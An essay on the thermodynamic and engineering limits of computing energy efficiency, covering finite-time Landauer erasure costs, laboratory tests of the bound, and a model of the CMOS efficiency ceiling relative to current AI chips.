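A conventional CMOS gate turns the energy that keeps its signal distinct from noise into heat every time it switches, so the practical minimum is tens of kT per switch. Circuits that recover that energy could dissipate less.

Designers could instead accept weaker barriers and repair the errors, but repair produces heat too. Tanabe (2026), in *Thermodynamic limits of information storage under persistent noise*, calculates the minimum heat for memories whose noise no barrier can suppress. If a memory uses two physical bits for each bit of data and can repair errors up to 100 times as fast as noise creates them, each physical bit dissipates at least 1.7 kT in the average time noise takes to flip it once. If repair can be only ten times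 as fast, the minimum is 2.6 kT. The memory keeps producing heat for as long as it stores the data, even if nobody uses them. Tanabe's figures exclude heat from the circuits that identify the wrong bits.

### The cost of speed

An erasure reaches the Landauer bound only if it is infinitely slow. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) gives the heat as kT ln 2 plus T times the total entropy that the process creates. The second term is zero only if the process is thermodynamically reversible, and it grows as the erasure gets faster.

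Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, work out how much more for a bit stored in the position of a small particle that diffuses in a fluid or a comparable system. If the controller can shape the energy landscape at will, the least average work W for an erasure that lasts a time τ satisfies

ln 2 + Var/(2Dτ) ≤ W/kT ≤ ln 2 + 2 Var/(Dτ)

Here D is the diffusion constant and Var is the variance of the particle's starting position, which measures how far apart the two states are. The extra term comes from friction. Moving the particle a distance Δx in time τ requires a force proportional to the speed, Δx/τ. Work is force times distance, so the loss is proportional to (Δx)²/τ.

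If the erasure time τ equals Var/D, roughly the time the particle would take to diffuse between the two states on its own, the minimum heat is between 1.2 and 2.7 kT. For an erasure ten times faster, the minimum is between 5.7 and 21 kT. Very fast erasures can reach the lower figure because the controller only has to push the particle just across the dividing line, which halves the distance and cuts the friction loss to a quarter.

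Konopik, Korten and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time parallelizable computing*, apply the same law to whole computers. They write the energy of one irreversible bit operation as

W = kT ln 2 + a/τ

where the constant a depends on the hardware. A serial computer with a fixed deadline has to speed up as the problem grows, so its energy per operation rises in proportion to the number of operations. A parallel computer can add processors and keep each one at the same speed, so its energy per operation stays constant. With a given power budget and deadline, the largest problem a parallel machine can solve grows in proportion to its power, while for a serial machine it grows only as the square root. AI training consists mostly of matrix arithmetic that thousands of processors can share, so it is well placed to benefit. The advantage shrinks if part of the work has to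 run in sequence.

The size of a in real electronics is much less certain. Konopik and colleagues estimate it at about 10⁻²⁰ J·s from measurements of an Intel Xeon Phi processor, on the assumption that all the energy its arithmetic uses is due to speed. At that value, the speed term would exceed the Landauer bound at a few operations a second. The 1/τ law describes devices that move gradually from one state to another, which ordinary logic gates don't. At a given voltage, a CMOS chip loses ½CV² per switch however slowly the clock runs, and it loses more to leakage the longer an operation takes. Slowing it to one operation a second would therefore not bring it within about a factor of ten of the bound, although the estimate implies that it would. The lowest experimental value of a that the study cites is 1.1 × 10⁻²⁹ J·s, for molecular magnets near 1 K. Even those would dissipate about a thousand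 times the Landauer bound for their temperature if they ran at 1 GHz.

In machines that compute with noise, accuracy also trades off against energy and time. A "thermodynamic computer" drives a noisy physical system into a state whose random fluctuations encode the answer, then samples them. Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing*, find that the minimum energy loss is inversely proportional to the driving time, while the squared error is inversely proportional to the sampling time. If the total time is fixed, raising the share spent on sampling from 50% to 90% cuts the driving time to a fifth and raises the minimum energy loss fivefold. Reaching that minimum would require full knowledge of the final distribution, which amounts to already knowing the answer, so Rolandi and colleagues also design near-optimal methods that don't need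 it.

Quantum mechanics separately limits computing speed, but this limit is too remote to matter by 2050. According to the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a system with average energy E above its lowest state needs at least h/(4E) to reach a fully distinguishable state, where h is Planck's constant. The review *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* combines this with the Landauer energy kT ln 2 and gets a minimum time of h/(4 ln 2 · kT), which is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ s at 300 K. This would allow 17 trillion steps a second, thousands of times the clock rate of present chips. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, shows that splitting the energy among more gates slows each gate in proportion, so parallel design can't raise the total rate. If the entire mass-energy of one kilogram were available, the limit would be 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Markov (2014),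 in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, notes that Lloyd's limit would leave room for 150 years of Moore's law and that a similar limit by Krauss would leave room for 600. He calls both too loose to obstruct practical computers.

### From erasures to operations

The simplest estimate of how many bits an operation erases comes from *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a note published by the research organisation Forethought. It considers an operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, and so discards 8 bits. Davidson et al. round this up to 10 to allow for intermediate results. At about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, that gives a cap of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above their figure of 10¹³ for present hardware. They describe the note as rough.

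The allowance of about two bits for intermediate results looks far too small for an ordinary circuit. The schoolbook method for multiplying two 8-bit integers needs 64 AND gates, one for each pair of bits, followed by 48 full adders and 8 half adders to sum the columns. A full adder has five gates and a half adder has two, so the total is 320 gates. The next multiplication overwrites each gate's one-bit output. If each overwritten bit releases kT ln 2 of heat, the cap falls to about 10¹⁸ operations per joule, a thirtieth of Davidson and colleagues' figure. An FP8 circuit multiplies shorter numbers but needs extra gates for the exponents and for a wider running total, so 320 is only a rough guide.

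All 320 of those bits count toward the minimum heat, even though the 16 input bits determine them all and together they can't hold more than 16 bits of information. This is because each gate acts only on its own wires. Condon and colleagues illustrate this with two people, Alice and Bob, who each hold a copy of the same random bit. If Alice erases hers, no information is lost, because Bob still has it. But Alice can't use Bob's copy, so her erasure releases as much heat as any other.

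How much heat a circuit wastes in this way depends on its layout. One of Condon and colleagues' examples is a circuit that checks whether n random bits are all 1 and then clears its memory. The obvious design combines the bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. It takes few steps but wastes heat in proportion to n, on top of the heat that erasing the inputs must produce. A chain that takes in one bit at a time wastes only a fixed amount however large n is. After a few steps its running result is almost certainly 0, so discarding it produces almost no heat. The first layer of the paired design produces n/2 results that are each 1 a quarter of the time, so discarding each of them produces more heat. The chain takes far more steps, so it is slower.

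Counting gates can therefore overstate the heat. Condon and colleagues also study a standard sorting circuit with around n log² n gates and find that, for random bits, it wastes heat only in proportion to n. These results assume that engineers can build any gate the second law permits, tune it to the statistics of its inputs and run it infinitely slowly, conditions that current CMOS is nowhere near meeting.

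An ideal machine could also make far fewer than 10 erasures per operation. The basic step of matrix multiplication adds the product of two numbers to a running total. If the arithmetic is exact, this step loses no information, because anyone who has the two numbers can subtract their product from the new total to recover the old one. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 takes two billion operations but has only 16 million bits of 8-bit input. A machine that kept every intermediate step reversible and then erased all the input would erase 0.008 bits per operation. The figure of 10 is therefore above the physical minimum but too low for ordinary logic, because it assumes a machine that erases its operands after every operation but clears its internal wires with almost no heat.

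The table compares these assumptions at 300 K with the 7 × 10¹² FLOP/J of a Rubin site at FP8. Its last row uses the 70 kT from the reliability example for each of the 320 gates, as if all of them switched in every operation.

| Assumption for one 8-bit operation | Energy (J) | Operations per joule | Multiple of Rubin site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits at kT ln 2 | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 5,000,000 |
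| 320 bits at kT ln 2 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 160,000 |
| 320 gates at 70 kT | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1,500 |

Computers are often said to dissipate a million times the Landauer bound, which falls between the first two rows. Pratt and colleagues put the gap at only about 10,000, which is close to the figure for a single switching event rather than a whole operation. Mamaluy and colleagues give 30 to 50 attojoules per switching event, or 10,000 to 17,000 times the bound of kT ln 2.

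The last row is the most relevant to conventional logic, but it leaves out the energy used by wires. DeBenedictis estimated in 2014 that wires accounted for 75 to 90% of a chip's energy. If that share stayed the same, the cap would drop to between 1.1 and 2.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the CMOS ceiling, converted to 8 bits with their square rule, is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. The agreement is partly luck, since the gate count, the barrier and the share for wires could each be wrong by a factor of two or more. But it suggests that most of the gap between the CMOS ceiling and the Landauer bound comes from discarding every intermediate bit, keeping signals well above thermal noise, and charging wires.

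## Laboratory tests of the Landauer bound

Landauer's bound went untested for about fifty years because the heat from erasing one bit, 3 × 10⁻²¹ J at room temperature, is too small to measure directly. Since 2012, physicists have erased single bits in several kinds of device and found that a slow erasure takes close to kT ln 2 of energy. None of the bits described below is a transistor, and the fastest measured erasure took about a million times as long as one clock cycle of a modern chip.

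### Beads in water

A group in Lyon published the first test in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in full. The group stored a bit in the position of a silica bead 2 micrometres across, held in water by a laser beam that jumped between two points 10,000 times a second. The bead sat at one point for 0 and the other for 1. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser, which lowered the energy barrier between the points from more than 8 kT to about 2 kT. They then moved the water cell so that drag pushed the bead towards 0, and turned the laser back up.

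A camera recorded the bead's position 502 times a second. The drag force was known, so multiplying it by the distance the bead moved gave the heat. The heat varied widely between erasures, and in some the bead absorbed heat from the water, so the group averaged over a few hundred runs. The average heat fell as the push became longer. The group extrapolated to an infinitely slow erasure and got 0.72 kT, 4% above kT ln 2.

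The bead ended up on the wrong side in about 5% of runs or more, which matters because an unreliable erasure needs less heat. If the erasure succeeds with probability p, the minimum is

kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

At 95% success the bound is 0.49 kT rather than 0.69 kT. Bérut and colleagues therefore averaged only the runs that ended at 0, to approximate a perfect erasure. They also counted only the heat from the push. They estimated from simulations that the remaining heat was 10% of the bound (printed in the paper as 0.7 kT, presumably a misprint for 0.07 kT). Neri and López-Suárez later related heat to error probability in a micromechanical bit and found values close to the expected limit (*Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature*, 2016).

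Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, used a higher barrier of 13 kT and got complete erasure. Their 200-nanometre bead floated between electrodes. Every 10 milliseconds, a camera located the bead and a computer set the voltage to apply the force that a double well would exert at that point. The wells existed only in software, so the experimenters could shape them freely. The work of erasure, extrapolated to infinite time, was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT.

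They also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but never tilted the wells. The bead then ended on either side at random, so the procedure erased nothing, and the extrapolated work was 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. This is good evidence that the kT ln 2 comes from the erasure itself rather than the handling of the bead. The review *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* reports that a logically reversible operation on a bit with an energy of 30 kT dissipated 0.01 kT, which supports Bennett's claim that reversible steps can dissipate less than the bound.

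### Nanomagnets

In the preprint *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014), Hong, Lambson, Dhuey and Bokor tested bits closer to those in a real memory. Each bit was a tiny magnet made of Permalloy, a nickel-iron alloy. The magnet is longer than it is wide, and its north pole settles at one end or the other. They ramped magnetic fields along its long and short axes over many seconds and used reflected light to follow the magnetisation of a large array of these magnets. Plotting magnetisation against field gives a loop for each axis, and the difference between the two loops' areas is the energy of the erasure.

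The result published in 2016 was about 6 × 10⁻²¹ J per magnet near room temperature. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Zeptojoule nanomagnetic switch supports fundamental limit of computing*, this is twice the bound but consistent with it, given the experiment's uncertainty. The result supports the bound less strongly than the bead experiments do. The method also averages over the whole array, so it does not show how many individual magnets failed.

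### A faster mechanical bit

Beads are slow because water resists their motion. Dago, Pereda and colleagues (2021), in *Information and thermodynamics*, replaced the bead with a silicon cantilever, a microscopic beam fixed at one end that vibrates in air 1,270 times a second. A laser interferometer tracked its tip, which thermal motion shifts by about a nanometre. A circuit created the two wells by reversing a voltage whenever the tip crossed the midpoint.

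When an erasure took 0.65 seconds, the mean work was 0.702 ± 0.006 kT, within about 1% of kT ln 2. All 2,000 erasures succeeded, but a sample of that size can only show that the failure rate is probably below 0.15%. Erasures lasting about 0.1 seconds required 10% more work than the bound. Curves fitted to the earlier data suggest that the Lyon bead would need two minutes to get within 10% of the bound, and the feedback trap would need five minutes.

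Faster erasures took more work partly because they heated the cantilever, as Dago and Bellon (2021) explain in *Dynamics of information erasure and extension of Landauer's bound to fast processes*. Merging two wells into one squeezes the cantilever's motion into half the space, which heats it as compression heats a gas. In a slow erasure, the heat escapes into the air as quickly as it appears. When each stage lasts only 5 milliseconds, much of the heat stays in the cantilever, and squeezing a hotter system takes more work. If no heat escaped, the squeeze would take kT instead of 0.69 kT. Drag on the moving cantilever adds further work.

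Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, tested erasures lasting about 0.5 to 18 milliseconds. They trained a neural network on a simulation of the cantilever to find efficient control sequences, then ran these on the real device. For a 0.9-millisecond erasure, the learned sequence used a quarter of the work of the hand-designed one. At speeds where the hand-designed sequence failed completely, the learned sequences failed in 0.1 to 1% of runs. They used close to the estimated minimum work for fast erasures, which at 0.9 milliseconds is 2.1 kT, or three times the Landauer bound.

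### A superconducting vortex

The newest result, which is partly simulated, comes from a much faster device. A superconductor in a magnetic field can contain vortices, small whirlpools of current that each carry one quantum of magnetic flux. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, cooled a niobium film to 4.2 K and looked for places where a vortex had two resting positions a few nanometres to tens of nanometres apart. They pushed the vortex back and forth with an alternating current, used a magnetic sensor on a fine tip to measure how far its motion lagged behind the force, and calculated the work per cycle from that lag.

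The measured work was as low as four times the bound per cycle, and it fell below the bound when the driving was weak or slow. Both results are for a full cycle, which moves the vortex from a known position to the other one and back, rather than for an erasure. An erasure moves the vortex at most once, and half the time the vortex is already in the right place. Fridman and colleagues simulated an erasure on the same device and found that it would take about five times the bound at 150 kHz. They estimate about ten times the bound at 250 MHz, where the vortex would have 4 nanoseconds to move.

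A bit this efficient would also lose its data in a fraction of a millisecond, because the barrier between its two positions was only about 21 kT and the vortex crossed it spontaneously some 7,000 times a second. Another pair of positions had a barrier of about 130 kT, enough to hold a bit practically for ever. But driving the vortex between them took about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J per cycle, around 750 times the bound at that temperature. An erasure takes about a quarter of the work of a full cycle, or nearly 200 times the bound.

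### Speed against heat

The table lists the results from slowest to fastest within each kind of device. For the beads, the heat comes from the fitted curves.

| System | Temperature | Time per erasure | Heat or work relative to kT ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bead in optical trap | Room | 32 s | 1.4 |
| Bead in optical trap | Room | 7 s | 3.3 |
| Bead in feedback trap | Room | 37 s | 1.8 |
| Bead in feedback trap | Room | 15 s | 3.0 |
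| Nanomagnets | Near room | Many seconds | 2 |
| Cantilever | Room | 0.65 s | 1.01 |
| Cantilever | Room | 0.1 s | 1.1 |
| Cantilever, learned control | Room | 0.9 ms | Just over 3 |
| Vortex (simulated) | 4.2 K | 1.7 μs | 5 |
| Vortex (estimated) | 4.2 K | 4 ns | 10 |

Every device that appears more than once needs more energy when it works faster. In the slower experiments, the excess over the bound is inversely proportional to the duration, as finite-time theory predicts. The excess also depends on how quickly the device responds, so the cantilever comes closer to the bound in a tenth of a second than a bead does in half a minute.

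A 2 GHz processor has a clock cycle of 0.5 nanoseconds, and the cantilever takes 200 million times as long to get within 10% of the bound. If the cantilever's minimum energy for fast erasures still held at 1 nanosecond, an erasure would take about a million kT, roughly a hundred times the energy that Mamaluy and colleagues calculate for switching a transistor. A device that reaches the bound when it runs slowly can therefore be far less efficient than a transistor when it runs at a transistor's speed. Dago and colleagues note that higher-frequency oscillators would respond faster, but the speedup needed is very large.

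A computer could instead use many slow devices in parallel, but matching the H100's 2 × 10¹⁵ FP8 operations a second would require about 6 × 10¹⁶ cantilevers. This assumes that each cantilever takes 0.1 seconds per erasure and that each operation erases 320 bits, as in the 8-bit multiplier described earlier.

### What the figures leave out

None of the figures in the table includes the energy used by the control equipment. Jun and colleagues state that they exclude the computer, camera and lighting, because they wanted to measure only the work needed by the bead itself. That is reasonable for a test of the principle, but the excluded energy is far larger than the bound. The laser in the Bérut experiment ran at 15 milliwatts or more, so in 30 seconds it delivered at least 0.45 J, which is more than 10²⁰ times the Landauer bound.

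A working computer needs some equivalent of the laboratory equipment, although that equipment is a poor guide to how much energy an engineered controller would need. Rolandi and colleagues list precise timing, voltage switching, leakage and data movement among the factors that together raise the energy use of real computation many orders of magnitude above the bound.

Information held by the controller can also distort the result. In *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, Dago and Bellon (2026) made their cantilever's circuit switch slightly after the tip had passed the midpoint. Each delayed switch took a little energy out of the cantilever and cooled it, and the measured work of an erasure fell to 0.78 of the bound. The bound still holds, because the circuit has to store which well the tip came from, and the measurement doesn't include the work needed to erase that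 memory. With a long enough delay, the measured work would be zero and the uncounted work would be kT ln 2.

The vortex figures leave out refrigeration as well, which would turn them into at least the same multiples of the bound at 300 K.

The experiments establish that a single bit can be erased with close to kT ln 2 of dissipation. The evidence comes from beads and a cantilever, with weaker support from magnets, and the 2024 review adds tests with a trapped ion and with a single-electron device near 0.1 K. The experiments are much weaker evidence on whether a computer could come near the bound, partly because computers need far greater reliability. Suppose a chip has a billion gates, each switching a billion times a second. If one switch in a thousand failed, as in the better of the fast cantilever runs, the chip would make 10¹⁵ errors a second. Limiting it to one error a year would require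 a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻²⁶ per switch, which no experiment with a few thousand erasures can test.

These experiments also tested each bit in isolation, so the results exclude the energy of charging wires between gates and are no reason to raise estimates of the CMOS ceiling.

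## Engineering models of the ceiling for conventional chips

Ho and colleagues estimate the CMOS ceiling by adding up the energy of single transistors and short lengths of wire. Their central result is a ceiling of about 200 times the H100's efficiency. Other engineers start from the circuits that chipmakers build today and put the limit at roughly ten times present efficiency. The estimates differ mostly because the engineers disagree about how little charge a logic signal can use.

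### The model

Ho and colleagues write the energy of one floating-point operation as

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

The term Q × N is the energy of switching transistors, where Q is the heat from one switch and N is the number of switches in an operation. The term C × L × N × V² is the energy of charging wires, where C is a wire's capacitance per unit of length, L is the average wire length and V is the supply voltage. N appears in both terms because each switch is assumed to charge one wire. The maximum efficiency in FLOP/J is 1/E, where E is the energy per floating-point operation.

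They leave out two smaller losses. The first is the current that briefly flows directly from the supply to ground while a gate changes state. They think this could raise the total by a factor of 1.5 at most. The second is the energy used to store bits, which is much smaller. They also leave out leakage, for reasons that depend on the voltage.

They consider 4-bit arithmetic, the least demanding format in use, because they want an upper bound. The table gives their ranges at 300 K and the geometric midpoint of each range (the square root of low times high).

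| Quantity | Low | High | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per switch (J) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| N, switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
| C, wire capacitance (pF/cm) | 0.2 | 2 | 0.63 |
| L, wire length (nm) | 12.5 | 190 | 49 |
| V, supply voltage (V) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.245 |

### Transistors

Ho and colleagues estimate the energy per switch by starting near kT and adding one or two orders of magnitude for reliability, which gives 4 × 10⁻²⁰ to 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ J. They then widened the range to include values from three earlier papers, which fall between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ J. Their paper gives kT ln 2 at 300 K as 4 × 10⁻²¹ J, which is actually the value of kT, but the error hardly matters because the range spans a factor of 33.

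The number of switches comes from a published circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers. Its 16 AND gates (6 transistors each), 8 full adders (28 each) and 4 half adders (12 each) total 368 transistors. Ho and colleagues round this down to 300, since designers can usually save transistors by optimising the circuit as a whole. Only about 10% of the transistors in a typical chip switch in a given clock cycle, so the lowest plausible number is 30 switches per operation.

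The upper figure of 3,000 allows for ten times as many transistors, all of them switching. The factor of ten covers control logic and other overhead, and Ho and colleagues check it against the H100. They multiply the chip's 80 billion transistors by its clock rate of 1.83 GHz and divide by its FP16 speed, which gives about 148,000 transistors per operation. They guess that at least a third of these, or roughly 49,000, serve FP16 arithmetic. That is about ten times the 4,800 or so that a bare 16-bit multiplier would need.

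### Wires

On-chip wires have a capacitance of about 2 pF/cm, and industry roadmaps show no real change in that figure between 2007 and 2022. Engineers could lower it with a better insulator between the wires, but silicon dioxide has a dielectric constant of about 4 and a vacuum has 1, so the gain can't exceed a factor of four. Thinner wires have less capacitance, but their resistance rises faster than their capacitance falls, which slows signals. Wider spacing also helps, but it makes the chip larger, so signals travel further. Ho and colleagues allow for at most a tenfold reduction in capacitance, which they regard as optimistic.

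They assume that the average wire will remain five times as long as the spacing between transistor gates. This ratio comes from an estimate for the H100. If the chip's whole 700 W went into charging wires at 1 V, with one wire per transistor and 10% of transistors active, the average wire would be 240 nm long, compared with a gate spacing of 48 nm in a 3 nm manufacturing process. The industry's roadmap projects a spacing of 38 nm by 2037, which gives the upper figure of 190 nm for wire length. The lower figure uses a spacing of 2.5 nm, based on a transistor gate 0.5 nm wide, about the size of one repeating unit of the silicon crystal.

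The paper gives the H100's transistor count as 8 × 10¹¹ in this calculation, ten times too many, but the 240 nm result matches the correct count. The choice of 1 V matters more because wire energy depends on the square of the voltage. At 0.7 V, the same power would correspond to wires of about 490 nm, or ten times the gate spacing. Assigning all 700 W to wires overstates their length, which partly offsets the voltage error.

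### A calculation by hand, and the simulation

With every quantity at its midpoint, switching takes

1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J × 300 = 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ J

An average wire has a capacitance of 0.63 pF/cm × 49 nm, or 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ F. Charging 300 of them takes

3.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ F × (0.245 V)² × 300 = 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J

The total is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ J, so one joule would pay for about 9.3 × 10¹⁵ operations at FP4.

Ho and colleagues run a Monte Carlo simulation instead of relying on midpoints. It draws a random value for each quantity many times and calculates the efficiency each time. The draws are log-uniform, so a voltage between 0.1 and 0.2 V is as likely as one between 0.2 and 0.4 V. Since C, L and V might depend on one another in unknown ways, they also add random positive or negative correlations between them, which widens the spread of results.

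The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4/J, half the figure calculated from the midpoints. Most of this difference comes from adding two uncertain energies, because a very low value for one can't offset a very high value for the other. For example, in a draw where the wires take a hundred times more energy than expected, the total is high however efficient the transistors are.

The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. Dividing the mean by 16 to convert to FP16 gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J, or 207 times the efficiency of the H100. The range within one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency, which Ho and colleagues summarise as room for a 50- to 1,000-fold improvement. They treat the central value as a median, with a 50% chance that progress stops before reaching it.

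### What the division by 16 assumes

An FP16 number has four times as many bits as an FP4 number, so a schoolbook multiplier for it needs 16 times as many gates. Dividing the ceiling by 16 therefore assumes that the multiplier uses all the energy or that any other energy use grows in the same way.

The energy needed to move numbers along wires grows only in proportion to the numbers' length in bits, as does the energy of an adder. If all the energy grew in proportion to bit length, the FP16 ceiling would be 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, more than 800 times the H100's efficiency. The multiplier design is also for integers, whereas a floating-point circuit multiplies only part of each number, adds the exponents, and often keeps its running total in a wider format.

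The gap between current hardware and the ceiling also depends on the choice of precision. The Rubin site performs 1.6 × 10¹² operations per joule at FP16, a factor of about 180 below the ceiling, and 1.4 × 10¹³ at FP4, a factor of about 340 below. The gap is wider at FP4 because moving from 16 bits to 4 raises the ceiling about 16-fold but makes the site only about nine times as efficient.

### The voltage floor

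The limit on how low the supply voltage can go comes from how sharply a transistor can turn off.

Below the threshold voltage, the leakage current falls exponentially as the barrier rises. A tenfold fall takes a change in gate voltage of at least

(kT/q) × ln 10 ≈ 26 mV × 2.3 ≈ 60 mV

where q is the charge of an electron. This quantity is the subthreshold swing. Ordinary silicon transistors can't do better than 60 mV at room temperature, however small they are. Bits&Chips, in *Nanowire transistor escapes the Boltzmann tyranny*, describes an experimental transistor that beats this limit by a different mechanism. If such devices could replace ordinary transistors in large circuits, the voltage could fall further.

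The lowest supply voltage at which a CMOS gate can still switch comes from work by Richard Swanson and James Meindl in 1972. For a transistor with subthreshold swing S, it is

V_min = (2kT/q) × ln(1 + S/60 mV)

An ideal transistor has a swing of 60 mV, so the logarithm is ln 2 and the minimum voltage is 36 mV. Ho and colleagues print the formula without the logarithm, which would give 104 mV, but they quote the correct 36 mV. Half an electron's charge times the minimum voltage is exactly kT ln 2, so a gate that switched a single electron at this voltage would just reach the Landauer bound.

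No practical processor could work at 36 mV. A 36 mV change in gate voltage alters the current by a factor of only 10^(36/60), or about four, so a transistor would pass a quarter as much current when off as when on. Ho and colleagues expect that correcting the resulting errors would use up whatever energy the low voltage saved.

A circuit uses the least energy at a considerably higher voltage. Lowering the supply voltage reduces the energy each switch takes but also slows the circuit, exponentially so below the threshold voltage. Because every transistor leaks for as long as an operation lasts, slower operations lose more energy to leakage. A 2005 study by Zhai and others, which Ho and colleagues cite, found that total energy was lowest at around 0.2 V for circuits such as a 16-bit multiplier. Markov also puts the practical limit at around 0.2 V and notes that simple circuits already reach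 it.

Slides by Shekhar Borkar of Intel give figures for a whole processor.

| Supply voltage | Clock rate | Power | Instructions per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 V | 3 MHz | 2 mW | 1.5 × 10⁹ |
| 0.45 V | 60 MHz | 10 mW | 5.8 × 10⁹ |
| 1.2 V | 915 MHz | 737 mW | 1.2 × 10⁹ |

Of these three voltages, 0.45 V is the most efficient by a wide margin. At 0.28 V, an instruction takes about 670 picojoules. Scaling the energy at 1.2 V by the square of the voltage gives only 44 picojoules, so more than 90% of the energy at 0.28 V is probably leakage. A complete processor has large memories that leak when idle, which may be why its most efficient voltage is higher than a multiplier's.

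Chips run at about 0.7 V today because speed is worth more than the energy a lower voltage would save. At 0.45 V, Intel's processor was nearly five times as efficient as at 1.2 V but ran at a fifteenth of the speed, so an owner would need fifteen times as many processors for the same output. Parallel work such as AI training could use slow chips, but at present prices buying them would cost far more than the electricity saved. *Practical Strategies for Power Efficient Computing Technologies* puts the possible efficiency gain for parallel applications at about eightfold, without loss of system performance, if designers choose a less extreme compromise between speed and power.

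Ho and colleagues also cite a 2022 article by Datta, Chakraborty and Radosavljevic, who put the practical minimum at 0.5 V because a transistor needs about 0.2 V to keep leakage acceptably low and another 0.3 V to deliver enough current. Dally also thinks circuits become too slow below about 0.5 V. Ho and colleagues set their lower limit at 0.1 V to include the results near 0.2 V but exclude 36 mV.

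### Why the model leaves out leakage

Leakage looked like a serious problem in older transistors. If each of the H100's 80 billion transistors leaked 10 nanoamperes at a supply of 0.65 V, the chip would leak 520 W, most of its rated power. In the 2010s the industry moved to FinFETs, transistors in which the gate wraps around a thin fin of silicon and controls the current much better. Ho and colleagues take a leakage of about 0.2 picoamperes per transistor from a study of low-leakage FinFETs. At that level the chip would leak only 0.01 W.

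A chip at their central ceiling that matched the H100's FP16 speed would use about 3.4 W to switch transistors and send signals through wires. Leakage would add only 0.01 W, or 0.3%, and they expect future transistors to leak less.

Leakage and voltage aren't independent, which weakens this argument. A transistor with very low leakage has a high threshold voltage, which makes it slow at a low supply voltage. To restore the speed, designers would have to lower the threshold, and in transistors with the ideal 60 mV swing, lowering it by 200 mV would multiply leakage by more than 2,000. At the model's midpoint of 0.245 V, 80 billion such transistors would leak about 8 W, more than twice the power budget for everything else. If designers kept the threshold high and let the chip run slowly, each operation would take longer and lose more energy to leakage.

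Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion holds only if the supply voltage stays high enough, and they leave a proper treatment of leakage at low voltage to future work. But their simulation samples a voltage below 0.2 V almost 40% of the time. Those samples have little wire energy and no leakage, which raises the estimated ceiling.

### How optimistic the ranges are

The 207-fold improvement from the H100 to the central ceiling would have to come from using about a third as many switches per operation and nearly seventy times less energy per switch. This assumes that a tenth of the H100's 148,000 transistors per operation switch, so an FP16 operation involves 14,800 switches at about 48 attojoules (48 × 10⁻¹⁸ J) each, wires included. At the central ceiling, an operation involves about 4,800 switches at 0.7 attojoules each.

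Reducing the energy per switch that far requires signals made of very few electrons. The energy a signal draws from the supply is its charge times the voltage, so the midpoint of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J at 0.245 V corresponds to about four electrons. The average wire takes another five. In *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing* (2005), Frank judged that ordinary field-effect transistors could not work with far fewer than about 100 electrons per signal. At the time, the smallest logic circuits used around 10,000.

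Reliability is a further difficulty. Frank argues that a signal needs at least 40 kT of energy, about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J, or thermal errors will make a large computation fail. About half of the simulation's draws for energy per switch are below that. At 7 kT, the bottom of the range, thermal noise would upset about one switch in 1,400.

Error correction could relax this limit slightly. In his paper, Frank argues that it can't help, because a bit spread over a redundant code needs at least as much total energy for the same reliability. Later calculations, some co-authored by Frank, are more favourable. In *Energy efficiency limits of logic and memory* (2016), Agarwal, Cook and colleagues found correction methods that lower the energy limit by about a factor of two compared with existing methods. DeBenedictis and Zima suggest that tolerating thermal errors might allow system energy to fall to about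 a third of projected levels. Gains of that size would not make 7 kT switches practical.

Quantum tunnelling, in which electrons pass through a barrier they lack the energy to get over, also limits how small transistors can be. Zhirnov, Cavin and Gammaitoni, in *Minimum Energy of Computing, Fundamental Considerations* (2014), calculate that the shortest workable channel in a silicon transistor is about 4.5 nm, and note that the industry's roadmap gave about 5 nm. The low end of Ho and colleagues' range for average wire length is based on a 0.5 nm gate. With a 5 nm gate and the same scaling rules, the shortest average wire length rises from 12.5 to 125 nm.

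The next table repeats the calculation by hand with stricter values. Each of the middle rows changes one quantity and leaves the rest at their midpoints. The final row makes all four changes together.

| Assumption | FP4/J | Multiple of H100 at FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| All quantities at their midpoints | 9.3 × 10¹⁵ | 410 |
| Supply voltage of 0.5 V | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ | 160 |
| Wires of 154 nm (midpoint of 125 and 190) | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 190 |
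| No improvement in wire capacitance | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 190 |
| 10⁻¹⁸ J per switch | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 120 |
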